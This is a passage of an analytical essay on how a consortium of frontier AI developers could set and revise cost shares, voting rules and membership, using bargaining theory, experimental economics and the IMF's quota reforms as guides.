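A fixed bargain can survive large changes in its members' positions as long as no member could do better by leaving. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, and in that sense stable, but it may not be fair, since a member may stay only because its alternatives are terrible. Conversely, a member with a better alternative may leave an agreement that all the others consider fair. Fairness depends on whether the members can justify the terms to each other, which requires a standard they may not agree on.

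### How quickly positions change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines language models' scores on many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures run only to mid-2026, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding in early July.

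Some changes in the lead were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies from GPT-4's release to November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in the lead. GPT-4 led for most of the first year, so the leading company changed roughly once every three months from early 2024 onwards. A consortium that reviewed its cost shares once a year could see the leading company change about four times between reviews.

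A new leader doesn't necessarily have more bargaining power than the old one. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (uncertainty range about 158 to 170) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (about 158 to 169). A gap of 0.3 points is too small to justify moving votes or money from one company to another. Epoch warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, that highly specialised models may get low scores, and that a model's score can shift when Epoch adds data about other models.

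The index is therefore good evidence that positions move quickly, but it would be a poor input to a cost formula. The bargain itself depends on each member's outside option. This can change more slowly than the index, because a company doesn't lose its testing team when a rival releases a better model. It can also change suddenly, for instance if a large customer decides to accept a developer's own test reports.

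### What a better outside option is worth

Suppose joint testing is worth $10 million a year to Alder and Cedar together, and each could get $2 million a year without the other. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions for dividing such a gain. The parties divide the whole gain. Parties in identical positions get the same amount. The units in which each party measures its gains don't affect the division. Removing a possible outcome that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

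Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If Alder gets x, Cedar gets 10 − x, and their outside options are a and c, they maximize:

(x − a) × (10 − x − c)

This product is largest when the two gains are equal, so x − a = 10 − x − c. Solving for Alder's share gives:

x = (10 + a − c) / 2

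When each company's outside option is 2, each gets 5. If Cedar's option rises to 4, perhaps because it has built a good testing team of its own, Alder gets 4 and Cedar gets 6. If Cedar's option rises to 6, Alder gets 3 and Cedar gets 7. Every extra dollar in Cedar's option moves 50 cents from Alder to Cedar.

Suppose the founding agreement fixed the shares at 5 and 5. When Cedar's outside option is 4, Cedar would do better under a new Nash bargain, but it still prefers 5 inside to 4 outside, so the agreement holds. When the outside option is 6, Cedar leaves unless the terms change. Leaving would be wasteful, because the companies would get only 8 in total apart instead of 10 together. Any division that gave Cedar between 6 and 8 would keep both companies in.

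However, Nash's formula may overstate what Cedar can demand. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models negotiators who take turns making offers and want to settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might collapse. When these pressures become very small, the outcome approaches a Nash solution, but the reason for settling determines which payoffs belong in the formula. The payoffs a and c are what the parties get while they are still negotiating if they are merely impatient, or what they would get after a collapse if the talks might fail.

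An alternative that Cedar can take whenever it likes works differently. Cedar gets the value of the alternative or what it would have got without it, whichever is greater. Economists call this the outside-option principle. Suppose Alder and Cedar would otherwise split the 10 evenly. Alder can ignore a threat to leave for an alternative worth 4, because Cedar would be giving up 5. If the alternative is worth 6, the threat is credible, and Alder should offer 6, or just enough more to keep Cedar from leaving.

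| Cedar's outside option | Nash solution (Alder, Cedar) | Outside-option principle (Alder, Cedar) | Does a fixed 5–5 split hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 6 | No |

Which prediction fits a consortium depends partly on what happens during a dispute. If the old terms continue until the members agree on new ones, both companies keep getting 5 while they argue, and Alder can wait. But suppose joint testing stops, and Cedar can get 4 a year from its own tests while Alder gets only 2. Delay then hurts Alder more, and the Nash split of 4 for Alder and 6 for Cedar is the better prediction. The default during a dispute therefore also affects how much a stronger member can gain from its strength.

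In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions against each other. Their subjects bargained over a sum of money, with an outside payment available if the talks failed. Economists had often put such payments directly into Nash's formula. The strategic analysis implied that the payment should make no difference unless a bargainer would actually walk away to collect it. The table shows the difference at an option of 4, where the Nash formula gives Cedar 6 and the strategic analysis gives it 5. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the Nash formula's.

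In a later experiment, Kahn and Murnighan (1993, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*) varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often failed to get all the available gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when theory predicted a larger difference.

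Together, the experiments suggest that a moderate improvement in Cedar's position won't disrupt a fixed bargain. Once Cedar's outside option exceeds its share, a new deal is possible but not at all certain. Alder may hold out for more than 4, and the two companies may end their agreement even though both would be worse off.

### Promises about future power

A member that expects to become stronger may promise not to use its strength, to reassure the others, but they may not believe it. James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A declining state may attack a rising one even though both would prefer a peaceful settlement, because the rising state can't bind itself to honour the settlement once it is stronger.

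Developers can face the same problem over two years of joint testing, which is again worth 10 a year. Alder is ahead in year one. It could use its lead to persuade large customers to adopt its own tests as the standard, which would give Alder 7 a year and Cedar 2, for a total of 18 over the two years. If Alder joins a consortium with Cedar instead, the two companies will get 20, but by year two Cedar's outside option will have grown to 7 and Alder's will be only 2.

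Cedar could offer Alder all 10 in year one and an equal split of the 10 in year two. Both would gain, since Alder would get 15 instead of 14 and Cedar would get 5 instead of 4. But in year two Cedar can get 7 elsewhere, so it will no longer accept 5. Alder can foresee this and can realistically expect at most 10 in year one and 3 in year two, or 13 in total. It therefore refuses to join and pushes its own standard while it still can.

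The size and speed of the change both matter. If Cedar's option rose only to 5, Cedar would have no reason to break its promise, and Alder could safely join. Powell argues more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts too far and too fast compared with what the parties gain by avoiding a fight. An AI developer that expects a rival to overtake it by a wide margin next year is in a more dangerous position than one that expects to fall behind slowly.

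Unlike states, companies have courts that can enforce their agreements. A contract could penalize Cedar for leaving, and a penalty of 2 would be enough to keep it at 5 in year two. Cedar could also pay Alder in advance, if it had the money. Courts are much less useful for enforcing cooperation that is hard to describe in a contract. A judge can order Cedar to pay its dues but will struggle to decide whether it lent the consortium its best engineers.

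### Choosing terms before anyone knows who will lead

The most attractive argument for a fixed bargain is that members can choose it while they are still uncertain about their own future. This resembles Buchanan and Tullock's argument about voting rules. If Alder doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind in three years, it has a reason to choose terms it could accept in either position. A member that later does badly under those terms can't easily claim that the others designed them at its expense.

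Uncertainty can also make an even split stable, but only if the lead keeps changing hands. Suppose either Alder or Cedar leads each year. The leader's outside option is 6 and the other company's is 2, while each gets 5 a year inside the agreement. A leader that leaves gains 1 this year. If each company is equally likely to lead in any later year, the company that left will average 4 a year outside, so it will lose an average of 1 a year from then on. It should stay if it values all those later years together at least as much as this year.

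More generally, let p be the chance that this year's leader also leads next year, and let δ be the discount factor, as in the voting model. If a company that leaves can never return, the leader stays when:

δ ≥ 1 / (3 − 2p)

| Chance that the leader keeps its lead for another year | Discount factor needed for the leader to stay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 100% | It never stays |

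The frequent changes in Epoch's index therefore threaten a fixed bargain less than they first appear to. Unlike a company that expects to lead forever, a leader that expects a competitor to overtake it within months has good reason to keep terms that will protect it when it falls behind.

The second case may soon be more realistic for AI companies. Globaia reports that METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, thought the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI that helps with research. If AI speeds up research more at one company than at the others, that company's lead could last and grow. But METR examined only one company and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and competitors may be speeding up too. It is too early to assume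 either that the lead will keep rotating or that one company will soon take it permanently.

The argument from uncertainty is also weak because founders are never completely ignorant of their prospects. The company with the most computing power can expect to lead more often than its rivals, and it will negotiate accordingly. Companies that join later didn't take part in the original gamble. If Birch joins in year three and has to accept the terms that Alder and Cedar chose, their uncertainty about who would lead does little to justify those terms to Birch.

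### Opportunism and grievance

Fixed terms also make it less profitable to spend money on threats. Under the Nash formula, raising Cedar's outside option from 2 to 4 increases its share by 1. Cedar would therefore spend up to 1 on a testing team that improves its outside option this much, even if it never intends to use the team and the team adds nothing to the joint value. If the shares are fixed, the same team is worth nothing to Cedar until its outside option exceeds 5.

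Other members may also resent the attempt. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option to improve its position against a buyer. If people care only about their own payoffs, theory predicts that the seller gains from this. But buyers may see the investment as opportunistic and become less generous, and the results broadly supported this idea. A developer that builds its own testing team may have good reasons, but its partners will have to guess whether it is being prudent or preparing for a dispute.

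Frequent renegotiation can also discourage useful investment. Suppose adapting its systems to the consortium's platform would cost Alder 3 and increase the joint value by 4. If Alder expects the members to renegotiate later and split the extra 4 evenly, it won't make the change, because it would get back only 2 and lose 1. It would make the change under an agreement that let it keep all 4.

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) gives a more psychological reason for fixed terms. It distinguishes the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from its spirit, which a court can't. A caterer who has to provide a wedding cake can meet that obligation with a mediocre cake. In a testing consortium, Cedar could grant access to its model on the last permitted day and answer questions only when the contract requires it.

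In their model, people cooperate fully if they feel they got what they were entitled to, and they judge this by the contract. Nobody feels cheated if the contract allows only one outcome, but if it allows several, each party feels entitled to the one it likes best. A disappointed party then "shades", meaning it cuts back on cooperation in ways a court can't punish. If its disappointment is worth *a* dollars, it imposes a loss of θ × *a* on the other party, where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how willing and able people are to shade.

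Suppose a flexible agreement lets the members set Cedar's share anywhere from 5 to 6. Cedar feels entitled to 6, and Alder feels Cedar should get 5. If they settle on 5.5, each is disappointed by 0.5. If they settle on 6, only Alder is disappointed, by 1. The total disappointment is 1 wherever they settle, so if θ is 0.5, they lose 0.5 a year to shading.

A fixed 5–5 split avoids this quarrel, but the companies lose 2 whenever Cedar's option rises to 6 and Cedar leaves. Under the flexible agreement, members have little to argue about in such a year, because only a share of 6 will keep Cedar. If q is the chance of such a year, the fixed split loses 2q on average and the flexible one loses 0.5 × (1 − q), so the flexible agreement is better if q is above 20%. These numbers are made up, but founders can do the same calculation by estimating how often fixed terms would make a member leave and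 how badly members would quarrel over flexible ones.

Hart and Moore recommend that the parties mainly fix terms on which their interests conflict sharply, such as price, and leave more freedom where they conflict less. An ordinary employment contract, for example, fixes the wage in advance and lets the employer choose the tasks. A consortium could similarly fix the cost shares and let its evaluators choose the tests. This works badly if the choice of tests greatly changes who bears the cost, as when one member's new model needs far more testing than the others'.

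Hart and Moore acknowledged that their assumptions about behaviour were strong and needed experimental testing. Hart later worked on such an experiment. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011) reported significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. On standard assumptions, the flexible contracts should have been better for everyone. An earlier version of the paper (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2008) reported that people often chose rigid contracts even though these sometimes made trade impossible.

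Hart and Moore also concluded in the 2008 version that people accept the terms of a contract as legitimate partly because competition determined them. This limits how far the result applies to frontier AI. A couple planning a wedding can choose among many caterers, so the winning price looks like the going rate. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a founding agreement among three of them may look more like the outcome of a power struggle. Hart and Moore add that people may compare their treatment with other deals. If a rival consortium offered its members better terms, Alder could feel shortchanged even under a completely fixed contract.

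### When fixed terms become a problem

The main objection to a fixed bargain is that it can end a partnership that still benefits everyone. When Cedar's option rises to 6, Cedar leaves rather than accept the old terms, although both companies would be better off with a division of 4 and 6.

Defenders of fixed terms can reply that the members remain free to agree on new ones. Alder would rather have 4 inside the consortium than 2 outside it, so it should make the concession voluntarily. This reply works well if Alder knows Cedar's alternatives, but Cedar has a reason to claim that its outside option is worth 6 when it is really worth 4.

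Suppose Alder can't check the claim. If it concedes, it gets 4 for certain. If it refuses, it keeps 5 when Cedar is bluffing and falls to 2 when Cedar is telling the truth. Alder does better on average by refusing if it thinks the claim has less than a one in three chance of being true. Some honest demands will then fail, and members will leave even though an acceptable deal existed.

A fixed bargain can also become unfair even if everyone stays in it. Suppose Alder's business collapses and its outside option falls from 2 to 0, while its share of the costs stays the same. Alder will now stay on almost any terms, so Cedar doesn't need to help Alder to keep it in the agreement. Someone who favours fixed terms could compare the agreement to insurance, since Alder accepted the risk of a bad year in exchange for protection in years when Cedar does well. I find this convincing only for risks the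 founders could have foreseen. They may have expected the lead to change, but they can hardly have agreed to bear the consequences of, say, a new kind of model that nobody had imagined.

Fixed terms also favour whichever companies were strong at the founding. A company that was strong in 2026 could still have a large vote in 2030 after it had stopped training frontier models. It might argue that it earned its vote by paying for the early work. That may justify repaying it, but it is a weaker reason to give it lasting power over other companies' tests.

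If the terms instead followed the members' strength at every moment, a smaller member would lose the protection that made it willing to join, and members would again have an incentive to build threats. Which rules for changing the terms would avoid both problems is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the members want the changes to achieve.

### By which standard are the terms fair?

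People could judge the terms by equality, by what each member contributes, by the risk each member creates or by how well each could do alone. Different standards can require different members to pay more. Suppose the joint work costs 8 and is worth 9 to each company, so together they again gain 10. Cedar does 60% of the work, and its model creates 75% of the risk that the tests are meant to reduce. Cedar's outside option has risen to 6, while Alder's is still 2.

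| Standard | Alder pays | Cedar pays | Net gains (Alder, Cedar) | Would Cedar stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal net gains | 4 | 4 | 5, 5 | No |
| Net gains in proportion to work done | 5 | 3 | 4, 6 | Only just |
| Costs in proportion to risk created | 2 | 6 | 7, 3 | No |
| Bargaining strength (Nash) | 6 | 2 | 3, 7 | Yes |

In this example, charging companies by risk and charging them by bargaining strength produce exactly reversed bills. The exact reversal is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the two standards are likely to conflict often, because the most capable model may well create the most risk and its owner often has the best alternatives. A public authority could insist that the company creating the danger pay, but a voluntary consortium that does so may lose the company it most wants to test.

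Members who favour equality must decide what to equalize. In the table, they equalize their total net gains. The Nash solution gives each company an equal gain above what it could get alone. Alder and Cedar can therefore both favour equality and still disagree about whether Cedar should receive 5 or 7.

"Contribution" is just as ambiguous. With only two members, applying the Shapley value to the gains instead of the costs gives the same 3 and 7 as the Nash solution. By that measure, Cedar contributes more because it could get 6 on its own, while Alder could get only 2. Contribution can also mean how much of the work a company's staff do, and a company may switch between the two meanings when it suits its case.

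The philosopher John Rawls rejected bargaining strength as a standard of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He was responding to Richard Braithwaite, who had tried to divide practice time fairly between a pianist and a trumpeter in neighbouring rooms. Braithwaite gave the trumpeter more evenings because his tolerance for noise put him in a stronger bargaining position. The trumpeter would rather have both men play at once than neither, while the pianist preferred silence. Rawls thought that giving people more because they have a better threat isn't a conception of justice at all.

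This objection is especially strong when a developer threatens to release an untested model. Other companies may have to give in because an accident would hurt them too, but that doesn't make the developer's demand fair. The objection is weaker when Cedar has a good outside option because it spent years building an excellent testing team. If Cedar's new share would leave it worse off than working alone, it can reasonably ask why it should subsidize a competitor. A sensible compromise would let members bargain on the basis of what they could achieve alone without harming anyone, but not on the basis of damage they could do.

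Even members who want to be fair may fail to cooperate if they mean different things by fairness. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in games where AI agents had to settle on one of several good outcomes that they ranked differently. Common training methods for cooperation worked poorly when the agents followed different norms, for example if one tried to maximize the total payoff and the other to keep payoffs equal. An agent could then treat its partner's idea of cooperation as a violation of the agreement and punish the partner.

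Alder and Cedar could end up in a similar quarrel. If Alder considers 5 and 5 fair and Cedar considers 3 and 7 fair, each will see the other's proposal as an attempt to cheat. Either division would give Alder more than the 2 it would get alone, but if Cedar could get 6 alone, only its own proposal would keep it in the agreement. Each company may also sincerely prefer the standard that favours it, which makes the disagreement hard to settle by appealing to good faith.

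Stastny and colleagues found that cooperation increased significantly when agents could follow more than one norm. An agent that accepts many norms cooperates with more partners, but a partner can exploit it by always insisting on the norm that suits the partner best. If Alder announces that it will accept any reasonable standard, Cedar will choose the one that gives Cedar 7. It would be safer for Alder to settle the standard in the founding agreement, before either company knows which of them the standard will favour.

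## Which rules let a consortium change its own terms?

A consortium can let its terms change without letting the strongest members dictate them if the founding agreement sets out when the terms reopen for negotiation, how much they can change, and who can block a change. Two parties need fewer rules because they can sign a new agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did with the American government's testers in 2026. With three or more members, each rule for changing the terms solves one problem but tends to create another, so a workable agreement needs several.

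### Review dates and sunset clauses

A review date requires the members to reconsider the terms at a set time, but the old terms continue if they can't agree. A sunset clause ends the agreement on a set date unless the members renew it.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled when renegotiation clauses are worth having. In her model, states sign an agreement without knowing how the gains will divide between them, and learn this only through experience. The less they know at the start, the more they benefit from a limited duration and a chance to renegotiate. Noise, by which she means variation in results that experience can't explain, makes renegotiation less useful because states can't easily tell whether the terms favour one side.

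Luck also affects how often a consortium should review its terms. Suppose the founders think the terms might permanently favour either company by about $2 million a year, while luck moves each year's result by about $4 million (both figures are standard deviations of a bell curve). If Cedar comes out $5 million ahead of expectations in the first year, the best estimate is that only $1 million of this comes from the terms, so an annual review would mostly produce arguments about luck. If Cedar averages $5 million ahead over four years, the estimate rises to $2.5 million a year. But if luck moved each year's result by only $1 million, the estimate after one year would already be $4 million, and an annual review would make sense.

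Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. After 25 years its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so there will be no further renewal votes. Members can therefore remove a sunset clause at the first renewal, so founders who want regular renewals should make it hard for a majority to abolish them.

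Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) tested a related model on a random sample of agreements covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. States set end dates more often when they were more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less often when these clauses were burdensome. In her book *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical agreement has an end date. Just over half of environmental agreements have one, compared with more than 80% of economic agreements. These figures count clauses, so they don't show how often states renegotiated when the date arrived.

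A sunset clause also gives more power in the talks to whichever member can best do without the others, because testing stops if the talks fail. In the earlier case, Cedar could then expect $6 million a year instead of $5 million. A review date gives a strong member little leverage, because the old terms continue while the members argue.

Each renewal also puts the whole consortium at risk. If one renewal in ten fails, a consortium that renews every year has a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals, compared with 81% for one that renews every five years and faces only two in the same period. Members may also stop complying with unwelcome votes as the agreement nears its end, because they have less future cooperation to lose. A sensible compromise is to review the agreement every two years and have it expire after about six unless members renew it, in a vote that no single member can block.

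### Triggers tied to measured events

A trigger reopens or changes the terms when something measurable happens, regardless of the date. For example, the members could agree to revise the cost shares whenever a company's share of the testing hours differs from its share of the bill by more than ten percentage points. If positions change just after a review, the members then don't have to wait long for the next one to adjust the terms.

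Who takes the measurement matters a great deal, because Cedar knows the most about its own model but also has the most to gain from misreporting. In year two of the cost example, Cedar paid $6.26 million under the old percentages and would have paid $12.24 million under proportional shares. It would therefore benefit from spending up to almost $6 million a year to stay just below the trigger. It might postpone a release until after the measurement date, submit a weaker version of its model or, worse, ask for less testing.

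An independent accountant whom no single member can dismiss would make misreporting harder. Averaging the measurement over a year would reduce the benefit of postponing a release. The members can also remove the sudden jump in the bill by adjusting a company's share only by the amount over the ten-point limit. On a bill of $26 million, a company a tenth of a point over the limit would then pay an extra $26,000, which would give it little reason to cheat.

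If the trigger depends on model scores, the threshold has to be larger than the measurement error. Otherwise, a gap as small as the 0.3 points between the leading models in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table could reopen the terms. The triggering event may also never happen. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, guarded against this when it extended temporary loans from its members. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 29 of 36 creditors agreed to lend until a planned increase in the IMF's permanent resources could take effect or until the end of 2027, whichever came first. The other seven set no final date.

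### The smallest sufficient adjustment

Reviews and triggers don't determine how far the terms should move. One answer comes from labour economics, where Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm that cares only about its average profit and a worker who prefers a steady income. Outside the contract, both can trade labour at a market wage that varies randomly. Either can break the contract at no cost, but they must then rely on that market forever, as Parlatore Siritto (2011) notes in slides on the paper.

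The worker would like a constant wage, but a constant wage may not be self-enforcing. If the market wage rises far enough, the worker leaves, and if it falls far enough, the firm hires someone cheaper. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both prefer to stay. In the best self-enforcing contract, the wage stays the same while it is within the current range and otherwise moves to the nearest edge. For example, if the contract wage is $20 an hour and the range becomes $22 to $30, the new wage is $22.

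The same rule can govern how Alder and Cedar split the $10 million a year that joint testing is worth to them. This example assumes, for simplicity, that each company compares only this year's payoffs. Cedar must get at least its outside option and can get at most $10 million minus Alder's outside option.

| Year | Alder's option | Cedar's option | Range for Cedar's share | Smallest adjustment | New Nash bargain |
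|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 to 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 to 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 to 8 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 to 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Cedar's share changes twice under this rule and every year under the Nash formula. It stays at 5 in year two because Cedar would stay at that share. In year three it rises just enough to keep Cedar, who would have left if the terms were fixed. The rule therefore avoids most of the haggling of constant renegotiation and the wasteful breakup that fixed terms can cause.

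The split looks less fair in year four, when Cedar's outside option has dropped to 3 but it keeps the 6 it gained when that option was strong, because Alder still prefers 4 to its own outside option of 2. In Thomas and Worrall's model, this persistence is part of the worker's insurance. In a consortium, a company could keep the benefit of one very good year for a long time. The members could agree that such concessions expire after, say, three years unless the company would still leave without them.

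Members that look ahead may accept a wider range of shares than the table shows, because they would also lose future cooperation by leaving. A notice period or exit payment has a similar effect. Thomas and Worrall's original model includes neither, and it also leaves out costly effort. Their *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts Redux* (2023) discusses the model's limitations and connects it to research on contracts where effort is costly. Those contracts are closer to the case of a consortium whose members have to lend their best engineers.

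The weak point is again the outside option, which Cedar has reason to exaggerate. The agreement can require evidence, such as a signed offer from another testing company or an accountant's estimate. It should also state the adjustment rule, because ordinary bargaining may not lead to the smallest adjustment. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who reopens talks after receiving a better offer elsewhere. If both sides are patient enough, the wage can settle anywhere between the outside offer and the entire net gain from the job, and sometimes the worker leaves.

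### Easier rules for tests than for shares

Tests go out of date much faster than a fair division of costs does, so the two need different voting rules. A technical board of independent evaluators could update the tests by simple majority, while new cost shares or membership rules would need a larger majority of the companies. This would prevent a dispute over money from delaying a new test.

The main difficulty is that some decisions belong to both categories. If the board adopts a test that doubles Cedar's bill, it has in effect changed the cost shares. A spending limit solves much of this problem, because any test that would exceed it also needs the members' approval. The amendment rule must also be at least as hard to change as the terms it protects. If new cost shares need unanimity but a simple majority can change the amendment rule, two of three companies can abolish the unanimity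 requirement and then raise the third company's bill.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) analyses which combinations of voting rules will last. In its model, a constitution has one voting rule for ordinary business and a possibly different one for amendments. A constitution is self-stable if its members, voting under the amendment rule, would not replace the rule for ordinary business with any other.

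Suppose five companies vote independently on new tests. Two are enthusiastic and each support 90% of proposals, while three are cautious and each support 30%. Each company cares as much about passing a test it supports as about blocking one it opposes. If a test needs three votes to pass, would the companies rather require four?

Raising the requirement from three votes to four matters only when exactly three companies support a test. In those cases, a cautious company opposes the test 64% of the time, so all three cautious companies prefer a requirement of four. The enthusiastic companies support it 96% of the time and prefer to keep the requirement at three. The companies' votes on other changes can be worked out in the same way.

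| Proposed change to the votes needed for a test | Companies in favour | Passes if amendments need three votes | Passes if amendments need four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three to four | The three cautious companies | Yes | No |
| From four to three | The two enthusiastic companies | No | No |
| From five to four | All five | Yes | Yes |

If three votes are enough both to adopt tests and to amend the rules, the constitution isn't self-stable, because the cautious companies will raise the number of votes needed to adopt a test. If amendments need four votes, the three-vote rule for tests survives. Requiring unanimity for everything isn't self-stable either. Even the cautious companies would vote to give it up, because they side with the majority in 68% of the cases where four companies support a test and one objects.

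The published abstract of *Choosing How to Choose* reports that self-stable constitutions always exist. In an earlier version, Barberà and Jackson found that this isn't guaranteed if members must use the same rule for ordinary decisions and amendments. This supports having a separate amendment rule, but in a consortium of three whose members care equally about winning and losing, a two-vote rule for both is always self-stable, however cautious they are. Moving to three votes matters only when exactly one company objects, and at most one company can expect to be the objector in more than half of those cases, so at most one would gain from the change.

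A bad rule can be self-stable simply because amendments are almost impossible. A good rule may stop being self-stable when the members change. If all five companies were equally cautious, a rule requiring three votes for both tests and amendments would be self-stable, because each company would be on the winning side in 60% of the close votes. If two of them then became enthusiastic, the other three would vote to raise the requirement.

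### Revising votes at the IMF

The IMF has spent decades trying to keep its members' votes in line with their economic weight. Each member has a quota, which determines its required contribution and most of its voting power, and guides how much it can borrow. The founding treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, and any change to them needs 85% of the total voting power.

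The United States has 17.42% of the IMF's quotas and 16.49% of its votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). The other members together have about 83.5% of the votes, which isn't enough to change the quotas without American consent.

In December 2010, International Monetary Fund (IMF) members with more than 95% of the votes approved a reform that would double total quotas. IISD, a research institute, reports that the reform would move more than 6% of quota shares to fast-growing emerging economies and other under-represented members. The reform also replaced appointed members of the Executive Board with elected ones, which required a treaty amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* explains that three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, had to accept this amendment. The quota increase had a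 lower threshold of 70%, but it couldn't take effect without the amendment.

Many governments needed approval from their legislatures, and the US Congress didn't give it until 18 December 2015. The People's Bank of China complained of a "protracted delay" in *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*. In late January 2016, the IMF announced in *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016) that its members had met the conditions. The delay had lasted as long as the maximum interval between two reviews.

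The next successful review kept each member's share, and so its relative power, unchanged. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) proposed raising every quota by 50% because, the staff explained, members still disagreed about a new formula and how far to move the shares. The governors approved the increase in December 2023 with 92.86% of the votes, three years after the original deadline. They asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches to new shares by June 2025.

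As a result, some members' shares are now very far out of line with the size of their economies. China has 6.40% of the quotas and Japan has 6.47%, although China's economy is several times as large. Members kept the institution funded by agreeing on the total, but because they postponed the division, the distribution of votes stayed the same.

Even the 50% increase has been slow to take effect. The United States must have voted for it, since the other members don't hold 92.86% of the votes between them. But the increase can't take effect until members with 85% of the quotas consent to their own increases, and the United States needs an act of Congress to consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented. Even if every member except the United States had consented, the total would have been only about 82.6%.

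The Executive Board can extend the deadline by simple majority and has done so repeatedly. In May 2026, it moved the deadline to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The journalist David Lawder reported that an American spending bill passed in March had left out the quota increase. In October, the Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

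Members have made some progress on how to discuss new shares. In April 2026, the committee of ministers that advises the IMF endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles. The IMF (2026) says they call for gradual reforms that better reflect members' positions, protect the poorest and avoid excessive change in any single review. But the principles don't include a formula, and any new shares will have to meet the same 85% threshold.

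The veto may also help keep a powerful member from leaving. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* points out that the Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, where the US vote carries unusual influence. The veto may not be the only reason, since the IMF also made policy changes that Washington wanted. Still, a leading AI developer might stay in a consortium only if it could block major changes.

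An 85% threshold would be even stricter in a small consortium. With six equal members, each has 16.7% of the votes and can block a change alone, which no single member can do once there are seven or more. Founders should also avoid requiring each member's consent twice. If Alder's representative votes for new cost shares, that vote should bind Alder, so the representative should get any approval needed from Alder's board before voting.

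A consortium could copy an IMF rule that lets a large majority change their terms without forcing the rest to do so. Along with the quota increase, the IMF plans to reduce the credit lines that 40 lenders have promised it. The reduction takes effect only if lenders providing 90% of the credit agree, and any lender that hasn't agreed by the deadline keeps its old credit line. By October 2025, 38 lenders had agreed, but they provided only 83.90% of the credit, and the United States was not among them.

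### Membership that follows the frontier

A consortium of frontier developers also needs a way to change who belongs to it. One way is to use a moving definition of a frontier model, as the Frontier Model Forum does. Its definition requires a model to outperform all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.

Under this definition, a company can remain eligible while it is somewhat less than a year behind the leader. Suppose the best widely used model scores 100 in January of year one, 115 a year later and 130 the year after that. In January of year three, the model that scored 115 has been in use for 12 months, so Birch qualifies with a score of 118. If Birch makes no progress for another year, it will need to beat 130 and will no longer qualify.

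A moving threshold suits a consortium better than a fixed amount of computation. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass a fixed threshold, including some far from the frontier, and members will find it harder to agree on anything. A moving threshold also prevents a company that led in 2026 from voting forever because of an old model. The published definition doesn't cover what happens to a member that falls behind, and most disputes would probably start there.

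The phrase "widely deployed" also gives the leader some control over the threshold. If Cedar offers its best model only to selected customers, the model doesn't raise the threshold, and weaker companies stay eligible for longer. If Cedar releases the model widely, the wide release raises the threshold for everyone 12 months later. Companies could also disagree about which benchmarks count, since Birch's model might be better than another company's at mathematics but worse at programming.

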